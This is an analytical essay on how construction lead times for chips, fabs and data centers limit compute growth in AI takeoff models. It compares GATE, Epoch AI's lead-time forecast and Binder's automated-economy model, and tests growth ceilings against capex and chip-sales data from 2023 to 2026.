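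These multiples are large enough to change what limits the buildout. A growth ceiling requires buyers to know only what they want this year, while a lead time requires someone to pay for capacity before the demand for it exists. Suppose chipmakers plan for growth of 1.25-fold a year and demand for chips turns out to grow 2.2-fold. With a two-year lead time, demand reaches about 3 times output. With four and a half years, it reaches almost 13 times output, and offering more money at that point doesn't help. GATE's planner has perfect foresight, but the model never requires it to commit money to capacity that will open four years later.

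Chipmakers also have a reason to wait for evidence of demand before building, because a shortage mostly hurts AI companies, while excess capacity leaves the chipmaker with empty fabs. By the time that evidence arrives, buyers are already waiting for chips. A growth limit based on past output includes some of this caution but doesn't separate it from the physical delay. A government guarantee to buy the output, for example, could reduce the caution without shortening the delay.

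Lead times also slow a reversal. Suppose the stock is growing 2.2-fold a year with a two-year lead time, and demand suddenly stops growing. Equipment and buildings already ordered but not yet in service equal more than five times the stock in use. If they all arrive, the stock grows almost fivefold in two years with no new orders. At 30% depreciation, it then takes more than five years to shrink to its old size. In a model with a growth ceiling, buyers stop buying at once, and the stock falls by 26% in the first year.

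Real buyers would cancel some orders, most easily those on which suppliers have spent little, and would pay for other hardware that had become useless, so the outcome would fall somewhere between the two models. The same delay would apply if a government froze new orders for a year to slow AI development. The stock would grow as before for two more years and then get no deliveries for a year. Restricting deliveries, or the use of chips already installed, would work immediately.

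### Time to build in economics

Economists have long had to choose between modeling a construction delay, which they call time to build, and modeling a cost of building faster. The best-known time-to-build model, in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982), assumes that new productive capital takes more than one period to construct. A firm in the model fixes the size of a project at the start, pays for it in equal installments, and gains no usable capital until the project is complete. Kydland and Prescott fitted the model to postwar quarterly US data and called the fit surprisingly good for such a simple model.

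*Essays in Investment and Macroeconomics* (Lucca, 2006) reports that later work was less encouraging, finding that the waiting rule barely changed how a model economy reacts to a change in productivity, apart from adding cycles that look unrealistic. The demand-jump table shows the start of such a cycle, with growth of 99% in the third year and 52% in the fourth. Across a whole economy, many unrelated projects of different lengths would smooth out these cycles. A takeoff would give one industry a single large shock, so the cycles may be real there.

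The rival approach makes it more expensive to invest quickly. Its standard form, in which the cost depends on investment relative to the existing stock, goes back to work by Robert Lucas and other economists in the late 1960s. In 1982 Fumio Hayashi showed that, for a competitive firm with constant returns to scale, the incentive to invest can be measured by Tobin's q, the ratio of the firm's market value to the cost of replacing its capital. GATE's equation for compute is of this type, but its costs rise more steeply with investment. In such models, investment jumps to its peak as soon as the incentive changes.

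In national data, investment instead rises gradually and peaks later. To reproduce this, macroeconomists attached the cost to changes in the amount a firm invests from one period to the next, rather than to changes in its capital stock. Under the older form, called capital adjustment costs, a firm with a stock of 100 that invests 30 every year pays an extra cost every year. Under the newer form, called investment adjustment costs, it pays nothing extra until it changes its yearly investment, for example to 40 or 60.

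### What the equivalence proves

If a lead time were mathematically the same as a cost of speed, GATE and the Full Takeoff Model would not need to treat lead times separately. Lucca (2007), *Resuscitating Time-to-Build*, comes closest to showing this. The firm in his model runs many kinds of project at once, can't resize a project after starting it, and doesn't know when each will finish. The projects complement each other, so if half of them are locked at their old size, enlarging the rest brings little benefit. The firm therefore raises its investment gradually. Lucca shows that, to a first-order approximation, this model behaves like one with no waiting in which the firm pays to change its level of investment.

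His thesis gives the exchange rate between the two. The cost parameter κ that matches a given wait is

κ = (1 − λ) / (λ × ε × (1 − (1 − λ)/R))

where λ is the chance that a project finishes in a given year, ε measures how easily one kind of project can substitute for another, and R is one plus the interest rate. In his simulations projects last 1.5 years on average (λ = 2/3), ε is 2 and R is 1.08, which gives a κ of about 0.36. If projects lasted three years on average, κ would be about 2.6. Doubling the wait thus multiplies the cost by seven. The formula also needs ε, which no construction record contains. Davidson had the same difficulty with the number of fabs the industry starts at once, and so did Epoch AI with its exponent.

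The result is valid only for small disturbances. A first-order approximation replaces each curve with a straight line that touches it at one point, here the point where investment is constant. Lucca's simulations change productivity or the interest rate by 1%, and the straight line works well for changes of that size. The approximation determines how sharply the cost function curves at that point, but not the cost of a tenfold increase. If the cost is quadratic with a κ of 0.36, a firm can raise its investment tenfold in one year by spending about 25 times what it spent the previous year. If every project takes two years, the same firm gets none of the increase that year, however much it spends.

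The random durations also mean that the model always delivers some of a new order immediately. With λ at 2/3, two thirds of new projects finish in the year they start. That suits an economy full of delivery vans, shop refits and office blocks, but not chip fabs, because two thirds of a new fab can't be delivered within a year.

Lucca's equivalence does not support GATE's rule, either in a takeoff or in ordinary times, because it concerns investment adjustment costs. GATE uses the older capital adjustment costs, which depend on the capital stock. Lucca also compares his waiting model with that form and finds that the two respond differently even to small shocks, because investment moves at once under capital adjustment costs.

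The evidence also does not clearly favor investment adjustment costs, the form for which the equivalence holds. *Investment lags and macroeconomic dynamics* compares a time-to-build model with an investment-adjustment-cost model and finds similar dynamics, but the adjustment-cost version fits the data better. *Investment adjustment costs* (Groth and Khan, 2007) used American and British industry data and a general formula that contains both kinds of cost. In every industry, the estimated weight on investment adjustment costs was close to zero. National data may therefore favor this form because adding up many separate decisions produces a gradual rise. If so, the better fit is weak evidence about any one industry, including chips.

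### What the estimates measure

Studies that estimate adjustment costs often find implausibly large ones. Lucca suspected that this was partly because they ignore waits. He generated artificial data from his waiting model and used them to estimate the standard capital-adjustment-cost equation, which leaves out the waits. This reproduced the familiar failures, in which costs look too high, past values of q matter when only the current one should, and a firm's cash flow seems to drive its investment. When he generated the data without waits, the equation recovered the true cost. A modeler who calibrates an adjustment cost on an industry with long lead times may therefore attribute the effects of delays to adjustment costs.

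Lead times do not explain everything, however. *Time-To-Build and Convex Adjustment Costs* (2001) added them to the standard model and still found unrealistically high adjustment costs in data on American firms. It also tested for the pattern that lead times should leave in investment, and could not reject that pattern in five of the sixteen industries. It found that lead times could account for about a third of the differences between industries in how persistent investment in structures is.

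Part of the disagreement may come from treating buildings and machines together. In *Investment and Time to Plan*, Himmelberg, del Boca and colleagues (2005) estimated the wait for each separately, using Italian firms. They found clear evidence of a two- to three-year wait for structures, but no evidence of a wait beyond a single period for equipment. This fits the compute supply chain fairly well, since the shells of fabs and data centers are structures and servers are equipment, though the most specialized machines, such as lithography tools, are exceptions.

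Epoch AI drew on British estimates to set GATE's adjustment cost for ordinary capital. Groth (2005), in *Estimating UK capital adjustment costs*, used data on 34 industries from 1970 to 2000 and modelled the cost as depending on investment relative to the capital stock. After a change in the cost of capital, the stock took about twelve years to reach its new long-run level. In her equation, 28% of the remaining gap closes each year, so the biggest step comes at the beginning. If a lead time were the only source of delay, the stock would hardly move until the new capacity opened and then change abruptly. The twelve years of slow adjustment are therefore not evidence of a lead time of any length.

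The published version, Groth (2008), *Quantifying UK Capital Adjustment Costs*, estimates adjustment costs at 0.05% of value added for each 1% rise in investment. According to *GATE*, Groth's work implies an adjustment timescale of one to three years, while a later paper by Groth and Khan gives a range of 0.1 to 10 years, depending on the data and the formula. Epoch AI chose one year.

Groth's most surprising estimates are for computers, software and telecommunications equipment. Their adjustment costs were small and imprecisely estimated, and she warned that poor data might be the reason. GATE's costs for compute are much steeper, but they measure something different. Groth's costs arise inside the firm that buys the capital, when it takes people off production to install machines and learn to use them. GATE's represent shortages at the firms that make the chips. A British bank that bought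 computers in the 1990s could install them cheaply because it needed only a small share of the computers the world made, so its accounts don't show what happens when a few buyers want most of an industry's output.

### When lumps average out

Individual factories don't adjust smoothly. *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs* (Cooper and Haltiwanger, 2006) finds that a mixture of convex and non-convex costs fits American plant data best. Convex costs, like those in GATE, rise ever more steeply with the size of the change. Non-convex costs don't follow this pattern. For example, stopping a plant to install a machine costs about as much for a small machine as for a large one. Firms facing such costs put off investment and then make a lot of it at once. In a sample of large American plants from 1972 to 1988, years in which investment exceeded a fifth of a plant's capital were uncommon but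 accounted for about half of all investment.

Groth used this line of work to defend smooth costs for whole industries. When thousands of plants invest in bursts at different times, total investment rises and falls gently, and a smooth cost describes it reasonably well. This defense requires many plants whose bursts fall in different years. But advanced chips come mostly from one company, TSMC, and a small number of very large fabs, and a surge in demand for AI would push every chipmaker to expand at the same time. Smooth models of American manufacturing do worst at turning points, when many plants change their investment together, and the start of a takeoff would be such a point.

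### Growth caps in energy models

Energy-system models, which search for the cheapest mix of power plants and fuels over several decades, have used similar devices for a long time. Without a limit, a model that finds solar power slightly cheaper than coal would switch the whole world to it in one step. A common hard cap takes the form

new capacity this period ≤ new capacity last period × (1 + maximum growth rate) + a small allowance

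Without the allowance, a technology with no capacity could never start. Other models use a soft cap, which a technology may exceed at an extra cost, so it can grow faster under a strict climate target. The hard cap corresponds closely to the FTM's ceiling, and the soft cap to GATE's rising price.

Researchers have often found that energy scenarios grow more slowly than coal, gas and nuclear power did in the past. Solar power later outgrew most forecasts by a wide margin. Both results suggest that the cautious caps modelers choose can be too tight over the long run, as a ceiling can be once new factories open. But these tests compare growth over decades, so an error that lasts two or three years hardly appears in them. Such an error does little harm in a forecast for 2050, but it affects the whole of a takeoff that lasts only two or three years.

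## Models that write lead times in

Two recent analyses include lead times in their calculations. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI estimates how long an AI company has to wait for each larger batch of compute, and expects a trillion-dollar stock of compute to arrive about five years later than the trend implies. In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) models a fully automated economy in which every building and machine takes time to build, and finds that the economy could still double in little more than a year.

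### Larger orders, longer waits

In Epoch AI's analysis, larger orders have longer lead times because they run into slower parts of the supply chain.

| What the AI company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 | Cloud companies rent out hundreds or thousands of chips at short notice |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 | Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips |
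| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 | Typical construction times |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 | Sites of more than a gigawatt; large American power plants |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 | 12–18 months for lithography tools, plus installation |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 | About 3 years to build TSMC's Arizona fab, plus permits |

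Several of these figures are choices within a wide range. Meta expects its Hyperion site, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years. The developer Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts at its campus in Abilene, Texas, two years after construction began. Epoch AI leans toward the shorter time because a developer can construct a large site's buildings partly in parallel. For power plants, it also uses the low end of the two to six years that large American plants have taken.

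Epoch AI concludes from the table that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A straight line through the midpoints of the six rows gives the same figure, but without the last row the increase is about nine months. Lead times rise more in steps than in a straight line, because a company can buy more compute at much the same speed until something runs out. The step from upgrading fabs to building new ones alone adds about two and a half years.

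The dollar thresholds are for one company's spending, but AI companies share the same fabs. Three companies spending $100 billion each would need new fabs, just as one company spending $300 billion would. Epoch AI acknowledges that TSMC may have to split its output between AI developers, so the longest waits probably begin at lower spending per company than the table shows.

### Five years late

Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute. Its spending on compute rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, and Epoch AI uses that 2.2-fold rise as the growth rate of the stock. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, so the trend reaches it after

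ln 67 / ln 2.2 = 5.3 years

or around the end of 2030. Epoch AI moves the date to about 2035. It describes the adjustment as a year of extra lead time for each tenfold increase, with the delays accumulating as the stock grows.

The rule alone accounts for less than half of that gap. A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold steps, so under the rule the lead time at a trillion dollars is about 1.8 years longer than it is now. If companies placed the same orders as before and each took that much longer to arrive, the stock would not reach a trillion dollars until 2032.

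The gap is about five years if companies wait out the whole lead time at every step. For example, a lead time of two years now and 3.8 years at a trillion dollars averages 2.9 years, and adding that to each of 1.8 steps gives a delay of 5.3 years. If Epoch AI's calculation works this way, it probably counts part of the wait twice, because companies already had to wait for chips and data centers in 2024 and 2025, and their spending still grew 2.2-fold. Adding today's two-year lead time to every future step makes sense only if investors become more cautious than they have been.

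### Why investors would wait

Epoch AI expects investors to be more cautious because the bets are getting very large while the returns remain uncertain. The second phase of Colossus, the data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousand times as much compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time, sell the resulting product, and look at the revenue before committing to the next step. Epoch AI built GATE, but it calls the model's prediction that the world should invest $25 trillion now "dubious".

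Under this strategy, a longer lead time also makes the evidence arrive later. Suppose a company buys $30 billion worth of chips from upgraded fabs, which take two years to arrive, and only then orders $300 billion worth, which needs new fabs and takes another four and a half years. The larger stock arrives after six and a half years, instead of the four and a half it would have taken if the company had ordered both at the start. The new fabs take equally long to build in both cases, so the two extra years come entirely from waiting for evidence. A real company would wait longer, because it also has to train the model and find customers. Epoch AI defines the lead time as running until the model is in use, but its table mostly covers the hardware.

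Epoch AI lists several reasons why its forecast could be too slow:

- xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.
- Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding. A government could also pay heavily for speed, in what Epoch AI calls an "AI Manhattan Project".
- Investors may not need to wait for revenue if better tests of AI systems let them predict it, and in that case they could order the next step early.
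- Robots and AI planning could shorten construction, which Epoch AI considers very speculative.

The Colossus record applies only to the data-center row. Nobody has built a leading-edge fab at a comparable speed, and fabs are the slowest item once spending passes $30 billion. Ordering before the revenue arrives would change the forecast much more than building data centers faster. In the example above, ordering early saves two years even though factories take just as long to build.

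Epoch AI also says a tenfold increase might plausibly add only four months to the lead time instead of eight, although its main rule is a full year. Using four months in the calculations above cuts the delay from 1.8 years to 0.6 if companies keep ordering as before. If they wait out the whole lead time at every step, the delay falls only from 5.3 years to 4.2, because most of it then comes from the existing lead time. The forecast therefore depends more on whether investors wait than on how quickly lead times grow.

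The least certain part is how much spending more can speed up construction. GATE's cost curve is supposed to represent this trade-off between lead times and spending, but Epoch AI says there is little evidence on it.

### How fast an automated economy could double

Binder's question is about the whole economy. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. He uses the version with 398 sectors, adds data on the buildings and equipment that each sector holds, and assumes that robots and AI do all the work. Growth then no longer depends on the number of workers, only on how fast the economy's physical capital can make more of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest rate at which this can continue:

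x = (A + D + gB)x

Here x lists each sector's output, and g is the growth rate. A is the materials and services each sector uses up per dollar of output, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B is the capital each sector needs per dollar of yearly output. Only one growth rate lets every sector produce exactly what the others need, with nothing left for consumption. When plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.79 a year, continuously compounded, so the economy doubles in about ten and a half months.

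Binder accounts for lead times by multiplying each capital requirement in B by e^(gτ), where g is the growth rate and τ is the average time between producing a capital good and putting it into service. Steel in a half-finished building could have gone into something already productive, and the faster the economy grows, the more output is lost by waiting. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, a half-year lag makes each dollar of building count as $1.49. The larger requirements lower the growth rate, which reduces the multiplier, so he repeats the calculation until the growth rate stops changing.

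| Lag for equipment | No lag for buildings | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even the longest lags in the table leave a growth rate of 0.46 a year, which doubles the economy in 18 months.

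*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 3, explains the pattern with a one-sector version, g = a × e^(−gL), which is the delay equation for the compute stock without depreciation. Setting a to 0.79 and L to the average of the two lags reproduces every figure in the table to within about 0.03. The equation also applies to waits far longer than Binder's. If every building and machine in the economy took four and a half years to become productive, as Epoch AI estimates for a new leading-edge fab, growth would be about 0.25 a year and the economy would double in 2.7 years. Long lead times are therefore compatible with very fast growth if the economy has already been growing at that rate for a long time.

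### The assumed construction times

Binder's own lags are much shorter. He notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days and that most factories take one to two years, and he suggests that robots working around the clock could finish one in three to six months. He then halves the construction time because builders add materials throughout a project, so the average dollar is tied up for about half the project's length. He assumes a lag of a few weeks to a few months for the equipment that goes into buildings.

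The assumption that money is tied up for half the construction time on average fits an ordinary factory better than a fab. Machines account for most of a fab's cost and arrive late in construction, so the average is less than half. But the whole investment is then tied up for another one or two years of trial runs.

In his summary, Binder assumes construction lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Doubling the cost of mining and fuel lowers the growth rate to 0.70 per year, and the lags lower it further to 0.59, which raises the doubling time from 12 months to 14. If every plant ran every hour of the week, the lags would lower growth from 1.20 to 0.95, and the economy would double in nine months. These figures support his claim that construction lags do not prevent doubling in about a year, but they are for an economy that consumes nothing. According to Binder's *AGI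 Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

Part 3 replaces the two lags with a separate one for each sector and adds a commissioning period for industries such as semiconductors, whose plants need time to start working properly. The resulting growth rate is 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 under the two-lag method, so the added detail makes little difference. Part 3 also finds that using better and older production methods could raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year. Lags reduce growth by a larger proportion at these higher rates. In the one-sector equation, an average lag of 0.3 years reduces growth by 18% if the rate would otherwise be 0.79, and by a third if it would otherwise be 2.

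Binder's sector lags assume that regulation and administration take no time and that physical work goes as fast as anyone has demonstrated. Both assumptions matter a great deal for chips. He keeps some minimum times, such as those for concrete to harden and for a fab to learn to make working chips. He also leaves out order backlogs. Buyers wait several years for a transformer, but he counts only three months of manufacturing and treats the rest of the wait as a queue.

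This is reasonable in an economy where each industry has already grown to the capacity it needs and the queues have cleared. It poorly describes the first years of a takeoff, when queues are long because the factories that would shorten them do not exist yet. Some of the lag figures are also rough, and Binder says he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance and polished them less than the main text.

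### Starting from today's economy

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy whose output is mostly construction, machinery and metals. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17%. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 2, Binder asks how long the present American economy would take to reach that mix. His model has a coarser table of 71 sectors and a planner who chooses how much to invest in each. The planner can't let consumption fall below its present level, and no sector can produce more than its installed capital allows. Binder tracks electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to expand.

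With plants running around the clock and no construction lags, utilities take 2.4 years to double. Average lags of 0.3 to 0.5 years raise this to about four years. Accounting for savings lengthens it a little more. If the economy invests half its output and the average lag is half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years.

A lag of half a year therefore adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, which would otherwise take 2.6 years at the same rate of saving. The lag adds more than its own length because the economy has to go through several rounds of building, each with its own wait. It needs more machine factories before it can make enough machines, and more machines before it can build power plants. Binder finds that the time to double rises roughly linearly with the lag. If that trend continued, an average lag of two years would put the first doubling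 more than nine years away. He concludes that lags slow the transition without changing its timescale, but this holds only for the short lags he assumes.

In Part 2, investment uses up steel and labor at once, but the new capital appears only after a lag. The model starts with no earlier projects under way, so no new capital appears for the first few months. An actual economy starts with projects already committed, which matters little when the average lag is a few months but a great deal when it is four years. Davidson's model errs in the other direction, since extra chips arrive as soon as spending rises.

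Binder also expects two simplifications to distort the speed of the transition. Assuming that robots are available from the first day and that investors immediately put their money into growth makes it look too fast. Starting from the present economy makes it look too slow, because the economy may have shifted toward machinery and automation by the time full automation arrives.

In a simpler calculation in Part 2, Binder imagines a new automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of American output each year. Total output doubles in around five years if that share is 13%, about what the country now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%. Cutting outside investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about seven years because the new sector soon finances its own growth. Epoch AI's cautious investors can't rely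 on self-financed growth for now. They have to pay for each step with outside money or with revenue that hasn't arrived yet, and they can't use robots to build the next fab.

### Are chips the bottleneck?

A reader of Part 1 doubted that the calculation captured the industry that is hardest to expand. The reader thought that doubling leading-edge chip production was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doing it every year with current technology might be difficult. The reader still thought chips were unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth, but wanted someone to analyze the possibility.

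In reply, Binder distinguished between how fast the economy can grow with what exists today and how fast it could grow with today's technology if it were built for growth. He argued that in the second case, chips are too small a part of the physical capital to be the bottleneck, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If fabs take longer to build than other factories, the economy can compensate by building more fabs. After modeling the transition, he was also skeptical that chips would hold it back. But he had not studied the question in detail, and said a chip shortage could be hidden inside a larger sector.

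The reply was that the outcome depends on whether huge spending can make up for long lead times in a very complex industry. Chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling instead of the first.

Binder's case is strong for an economy that already has the right composition. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, an industry with a lead time of 4.5 years has to begin about 14 times as much capacity as it is currently bringing into service. That seems affordable for an economy in which data centers account for 0.5% of output. The calculation also requires surprisingly few chips. Using Carlsmith's (2020) estimate of the human brain's computing power, Binder finds that a server with eight H100s could replace about 130 workers. At that rate, about 10 million H100s could replace all of the roughly 160 million American workers, and Dean forecasts four times that many H100s in the world by the end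 of 2026.

Plausible values for that estimate of the brain span four orders of magnitude. Making both robots and compute ten times as expensive lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.46. Binder accepts that compute costs a thousand times higher could hold the economy back, but expects this to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling. He also assumes that companies have finished the research needed to create AI workers. This assumption doesn't suit a takeoff model, because the compute that AI companies use for training and experiments drives much of the takeoff.

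The argument for a bottleneck is stronger in the transition, and the 71-sector table is the model's weak point. The table includes ASML's lithography machines in "machinery", an industry whose output doubles within months in Part 2, far faster than the 30% expansion that ASML plans for 2027. In the model, general toolmaking capacity can therefore supply lithography machines. Binder suspected that using a larger sector might hide this mistake.

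Industry evidence suggests that chips, rather than electricity, are the tighter limit in the short term. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that cloud companies told him they began arranging electricity five or six years ago and now want him to solve the silicon shortage first. TSMC's own expansion started too late to match the power they had arranged.

In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, the Samsung engineer also argues that robots would add little. Leading-edge fabs already run almost without people, except for maintenance and repair, and he guesses that perfectly reliable humanoid robots might raise output by less than 1%. He would change his mind if AI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, or if fabs could predict their defects without running wafers. His skepticism partly depends on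 Epoch AI's, because he cites its one-year rule as evidence. His argument about robots is more about running fabs than building the factories that make their tools, where Binder expects most of the gain.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep chipmakers from supplying more than 10^36 operations of cumulative compute by 2034. That is about a million times the largest training run that Epoch AI thought chip supply would allow in 2030, so the limit leaves room for a very large expansion. Full automation would remove the limit if AI could do the work of those skilled people.

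### The same growth rate, two different questions

Epoch AI's and Binder's results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both analyses happen to start from a continuous growth rate of 0.79 a year, which is the rate of OpenAI's 2.2-fold annual growth and of Binder's automated economy before lags. Epoch AI's forecast of a trillion dollars in 2035 implies average growth of about 0.43 a year, which corresponds to an average wait of 1.4 years in the one-sector equation. Binder's lags lower his rate to between 0.59 and 0.68, depending on what else he includes.

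The conclusions differ partly because each compares its result with a different baseline. Growth of 0.43 is a sharp slowdown for an AI company that has been more than doubling its compute every year, while growth of 0.59 is explosive for an economy that normally grows at 3%. The questions also differ. Epoch AI asks when a particular company will have a trillion dollars of compute, so a delay of a few years changes its answer. Binder asks whether an automated economy could keep doubling quickly, which a delay of a few years at the start doesn't affect.

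The models also differ in who decides how much to invest. Epoch AI's investors don't know whether AI will be profitable and want to see revenue first, while Binder's planner knows it will be and reinvests everything that people don't need. Binder's rate is therefore an upper limit on the growth that the production methods allow. A note posted with Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes the same point, arguing that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

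A takeoff falls between the two cases. It starts with today's fabs and investors who are only partly convinced, and it may end with AI that can build factories. Epoch AI's forecast doesn't include feedback from AI to construction, though it mentions that robots might help. Binder's transition includes the feedback, but it has no separate chip industry and uses a lag of a few months, while new fabs now take years. A takeoff model would need both the feedback and a separate chip industry, with long lead times at first and short ones only after robots have built the factories that make them possible.

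## The ceilings against the buildout of 2023 to 2026

Demand for AI chips jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Companies have since bought enough hardware that the models' limits can be compared with real growth, although the jump in demand was much smaller than the ones the models simulate.

### What companies spent and what they got

Most of the money appears in the accounts of a few cloud companies as capital expenditure (capex), or spending on buildings and equipment. Published totals for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 differ. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reports a Bloomberg figure of $359 billion, Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) gives about $410 billion, and Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $416 billion.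 Part of the difference is probably due to finance leases, through which a company acquires servers with debt that it repays over their useful life. Platformonomics includes these leases, but some companies leave them out of their own totals. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* avoids this inconsistency by counting both cash spending and new finance leases from regulatory filings, for the same four companies plus Oracle.

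*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined spending guidance for 2026 at $720–740 billion. They had spent more than $515 billion of that by the end of September. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates chip sales and prices by quarter and chip type.

| Series | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, with finance leases | – | – | $251 billion | $416 billion | $720–740 billion (guidance) |
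| The same, as a share of world output | – | – | 0.23% | 0.38% | 0.66% |
| Capex of those four and Oracle, from filings | – | about $160 billion (trend) | about $270 billion (trend) | almost $500 billion | $770 billion (trend) |
| Value of AI chips sold | $10 billion | $32 billion | $108 billion | $135 billion (to September) | – |
| AI chips sold, in H100-equivalents | 0.28 million | 1.3 million | 5.3 million | 9.7 million (to September) | – |
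| Growth of the world's installed AI compute | – | – | – | 3-fold | 2.6-fold (latest year measured) |

The shares assume world output of $110 trillion throughout, and the trend figures come from Epoch AI's trend line of 70% growth a year. The two chip sales rows are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. They cover Nvidia and Google from 2022 but AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, and they count chips sold, some of which may not be running yet.

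Capex is a rough measure of spending on compute. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and Google says 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking and the rest to data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so their spending has probably grown a little faster than the whole buildout.

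Guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely, which would be growth of about 37%.

### The growth ceiling

After wake-up, the Full Takeoff Model lets spending on compute grow by 25% a year. The four companies' capex grew by 66% in 2025 and will grow by about 75% in 2026 if they meet their guidance. If it had grown by 25% a year from 2024, it would be $390 billion in 2026, little more than half the guidance.

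Spending on chips grew even faster at first. It tripled in 2023 and almost tripled again in 2024, counting only Nvidia and Google to keep the coverage consistent. In the first nine months of 2025 it was 84% higher than in the same months of 2024. Each increase exceeds the highest rate Davidson found plausible, 40% compounded continuously, or 49% a year. The model's growth rates are also too low if wake-up hasn't happened yet, because the fastest growth he extrapolated for AI chips before wake-up was about 34% a year.

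The ceiling would have looked sensible given the longer-term trend. Axios reports that Bloomberg's series rose from $31 billion to $359 billion over a decade, average growth of 28% a year.

Davidson's forecast for hardware per dollar did better. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he expected it to double about every three years at first after wake-up. The average price of computing power, calculated from the value of chips sold, fell from about $35,500 per H100-equivalent in 2022 to $14,000 in 2025, a 2.5-fold improvement. Some of this comes from a rising share of chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and get more cheaply. But Nvidia's own prices also fell, from $25,000 for an H100 to $14,600 per H100-equivalent for its successor, the B200. The model's error is mostly in its limit on how much buyers spend.

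Davidson's ceiling covers all compute, while these figures cover only the fast-growing part. That difference was a good defense of the ceiling in 2023, when AI chips were a small part of the chip industry. Deloitte now estimates that they bring in about half of the industry's revenue. At that share, 80% growth in AI chip sales raises the total by 40% even if sales of all other chips stay flat.

### Redirected lines and new plant

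A model with a two-year lead time and no spare capacity would also have failed this test. If demand jumped around the start of 2023, the model would show no extra chips until 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth.

Chipmakers could respond so quickly because they already had the fabs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the silicon for an AI chip is made about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and it is packaged about 8 weeks before. When TSMC gives an AI company wafers that would have gone to a phone maker, the company waits around four months for the chips.

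Chip sales grew about 11-fold between 2023 and 2025, from 1.3 million H100-equivalents to roughly 14 million. (The second figure uses Epoch AI's estimate that new installed compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024.) Wafer counts allow a rough division of this growth. Dean estimated that AI chips used 3% of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2023, out of about 2.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 12% in 2025, out of 3.2 to 3.5 million worldwide. So

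11 ≈ 4 (larger share of wafers) × 1.3 (more wafers) × 2.1 (more computing per wafer)

Redirection did the most and new fab capacity did the least.

Only the factor of 1.3 is much evidence of how long it takes to build a fab. The two counts are about 1.7 years apart, and they differ in scope because TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced wafers. Depending on how one corrects for that, wafer supply grew 11% to 19% a year, below Davidson's 25%. His ceiling therefore looks reasonable for the industry he had in mind, one that has to build new fabs to grow. It failed for AI chips because AI started with a tiny share of that industry's output and could take a larger one.

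Growth in packaging did need new plant, because AI chips use nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and there was little to redirect from other products. The middle of Epoch AI's range for that capacity is about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, far faster than any ceiling near 25% allows. Packaging lines are much quicker to add than fabs, so a model with one growth rate for all of compute was bound to be wrong about at least one of them.

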